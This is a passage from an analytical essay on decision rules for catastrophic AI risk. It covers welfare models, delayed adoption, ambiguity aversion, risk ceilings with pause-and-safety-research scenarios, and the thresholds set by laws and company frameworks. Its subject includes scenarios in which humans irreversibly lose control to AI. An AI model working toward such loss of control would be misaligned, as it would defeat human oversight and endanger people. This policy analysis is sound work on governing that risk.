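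In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), Antony Millner argues that extending the theorem answers most of the criticisms, including the doubts about fat tails, but that the criticism of the utility function succeeds. Replacing that function requires a judgement about how bad human extinction would be. For extinction from AI, this means that the infinite loss can be avoided but λ still matters. An infinite loss becomes possible again if a failed AI could leave people alive in conditions worse than death, because the zero assigned to death is then no longer the lowest possible value.

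The gains can also be infinite. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the good outcome has infinite value if γ is 0.7, the discount rate is 3% and growth after a takeover is 10% or more. The planner then accepts any risk short of certain extinction. If growth is 5%, the value is finite and the planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 40%.

### Adopting slowly while people learn

If the risk is unknown now but may become clearer, that is a reason to wait. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it may turn out to be dangerous. If a disaster reveals the danger, some industries that adopted the new technology cannot switch back to the old one.

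A simplified version of their condition is that an industry should adopt when

b > μ·λ·η·d / (ρ − g).

Here b is the yearly gain as a share of output, μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ is now the yearly chance of a disaster if it is. η is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and d is the net yearly harm it would then suffer. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the growth rate g turns that growing yearly harm into a lump sum.

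If b is 5%, λ is 5%, η is 50%, d is 20%, ρ is 5% and g is 1%, the industry should adopt once μ is below 40%. If μ starts at 60% and no disaster occurs, it takes about 16 years to fall that far. Industries that would lose less in a disaster, or could more easily reverse adoption, can start earlier, so adoption is gradual.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth can be a reason to go more slowly when the harm is proportional to the technology's productivity. If g is 3% instead of 1%, the lasting harm counts twice as much and μ has to fall to 20%, which takes about 36 years.

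The main objection is that people may learn little about a technology without using it. In the simplified condition, a year without a disaster is reassuring even if the industry has not adopted the technology, because a disaster elsewhere could have revealed the danger. Nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, so evidence about that risk has to come from tests, smaller failures or research into how the systems work. Waiting also means more deaths if AI would cure diseases, as in Bostrom's timing model.

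### Giving bad models extra weight

A planner may refuse to average the estimates because nobody knows how much weight each deserves. Economists call this attitude ambiguity aversion. In its most extreme form, the planner judges each option by the worst plausible model. A milder version replaces the average with

−(1/k)·log(sum of πᵢ·e^(−k·Vᵢ)),

where Vᵢ is expected utility if model i is right, πᵢ is the weight on that model and k is the degree of aversion. When k is close to zero, the formula gives the ordinary average. When k is very large, it gives the worst case.

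In Jones's second model with γ at 2, average yearly utility is 6.5 without AI. With AI and 10% growth, it is 6.83 if the sceptical forecasters are right and 5.47 if the concerned forecasters are right. With k at 1, the planner rejects the AI once the concerned group has 13% of the weight, instead of 24%. With k at 5, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

The decision therefore depends on k and on which models the planner considers plausible. If those models include Yudkowsky's estimate, a planner using the most extreme version of the rule rejects the AI regardless of the other estimates. The calculation above also treats a future without AI as safe. Someone who fears that engineered pandemics will otherwise end humanity could use the same rule to argue for building AI quickly.

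In the basic model of Florian Mudekereza's *Robust Social Planning* (2025), a utilitarian planner who worries that everybody's beliefs may be wrong ends up adopting one person's belief rather than combining them all. Citizens might reasonably object to basing a policy for the whole world on one person's belief.

### A ceiling on risk

Regulators could also set a maximum probability of catastrophe and let companies act freely below it. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests a cap such as 1% existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk. But a government may also want to limit delay so that a foreign rival does not take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a government can promise both to keep risk below a cap and to limit delay.

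Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Some of the danger comes from each step to a stronger model and some from each month of running the current one, so a pause stops only the first kind.

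Safety research during the pause makes every later model less dangerous. If the lab then follows the path it would have followed anyway, a short delay lowers the total risk when

m·A > w.

Here m is the proportional reduction in later danger from one more month of research, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger of staying with the current model. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard H, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.386.

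At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's delay is clearly worthwhile, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The benefit shrinks as the models get stronger. After about month 15.9, a delay raises the chance of catastrophe, because the current model is itself dangerous by then and there is little danger left that new knowledge could prevent. If the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research during the pause, delay helps until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, delay stops helping at month 14.8.

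Nobody has measured m. Gan chose its value so that a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk to 40%, the level the AI Futures Project expects under a system of risk caps. If safety research achieved nothing, such a delay would only lengthen the period of danger.

Gan then sets a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and allows a year's delay. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Even if the lab used all its computing power for safety, it would need 17 of the 30 available months to close that gap. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

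In one plan, the lab does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development needs only an eighth of it and most of the rest can go to safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at that minimum it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get no service for two and a half years and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years.

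An 8% risk is above Jones's 4.9% cut-off but well below the 29% cut-off for an AI that also halves the death rate. A plan that stays within the ceiling can therefore pass or fail a welfare test, depending on what AI would do for people. Gan reports both the risk and the lost services but doesn't weigh them against each other. The ceiling guarantees very little, since a lab that stayed exactly at the limit for all 30 months would create a 77% chance of catastrophe.

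The most serious objection to a ceiling is that assessors must measure a risk that experts disagree about widely. Limits on how companies use their computing power are easier to enforce, because inspectors can observe chips, but they fix the pace of development and leave the risk uncertain. In Gan's scenario, requiring companies to devote minimum shares of computing power to customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points if the safety research achieves nothing.

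### Thresholds in law and company policy

The thresholds governments and companies have written mostly describe the size of a disaster and leave out its probability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no probability above which a company must stop. It requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them.

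OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It requires safeguards when a model has certain abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Companies that follow the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI define for themselves which risks are acceptable and go ahead with a model only if it meets that standard.

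These thresholds also imply very different dollar values for a life. California's law treats 50 casualties like $1 billion in damage, or $20 million each. OpenAI's figures imply something like $100 million per death. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which implies $100,000 per death. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years. The financial threshold is so low that we can infer little from these estimates about how many people the experts expect to die.

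None of these thresholds is based on weighing a model's benefits against the deaths it might cause. Meta came closer in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, where it committed to considering a model's benefits along with its risks, but it did not specify how much benefit would make up for a given amount of risk.

Regulation of older industries has combined a ceiling on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, in all but exceptional cases. Below that level, operators must keep reducing the risk until further safety would cost grossly more than it is worth. The agency also considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is expected more often than once in 5,000 years. It can set such limits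 because engineers can estimate how often valves and pipes fail. A cap of 1% a month on the risk from a single AI company would allow more than 1,000 times the yearly risk that the agency tolerates for a member of the public.
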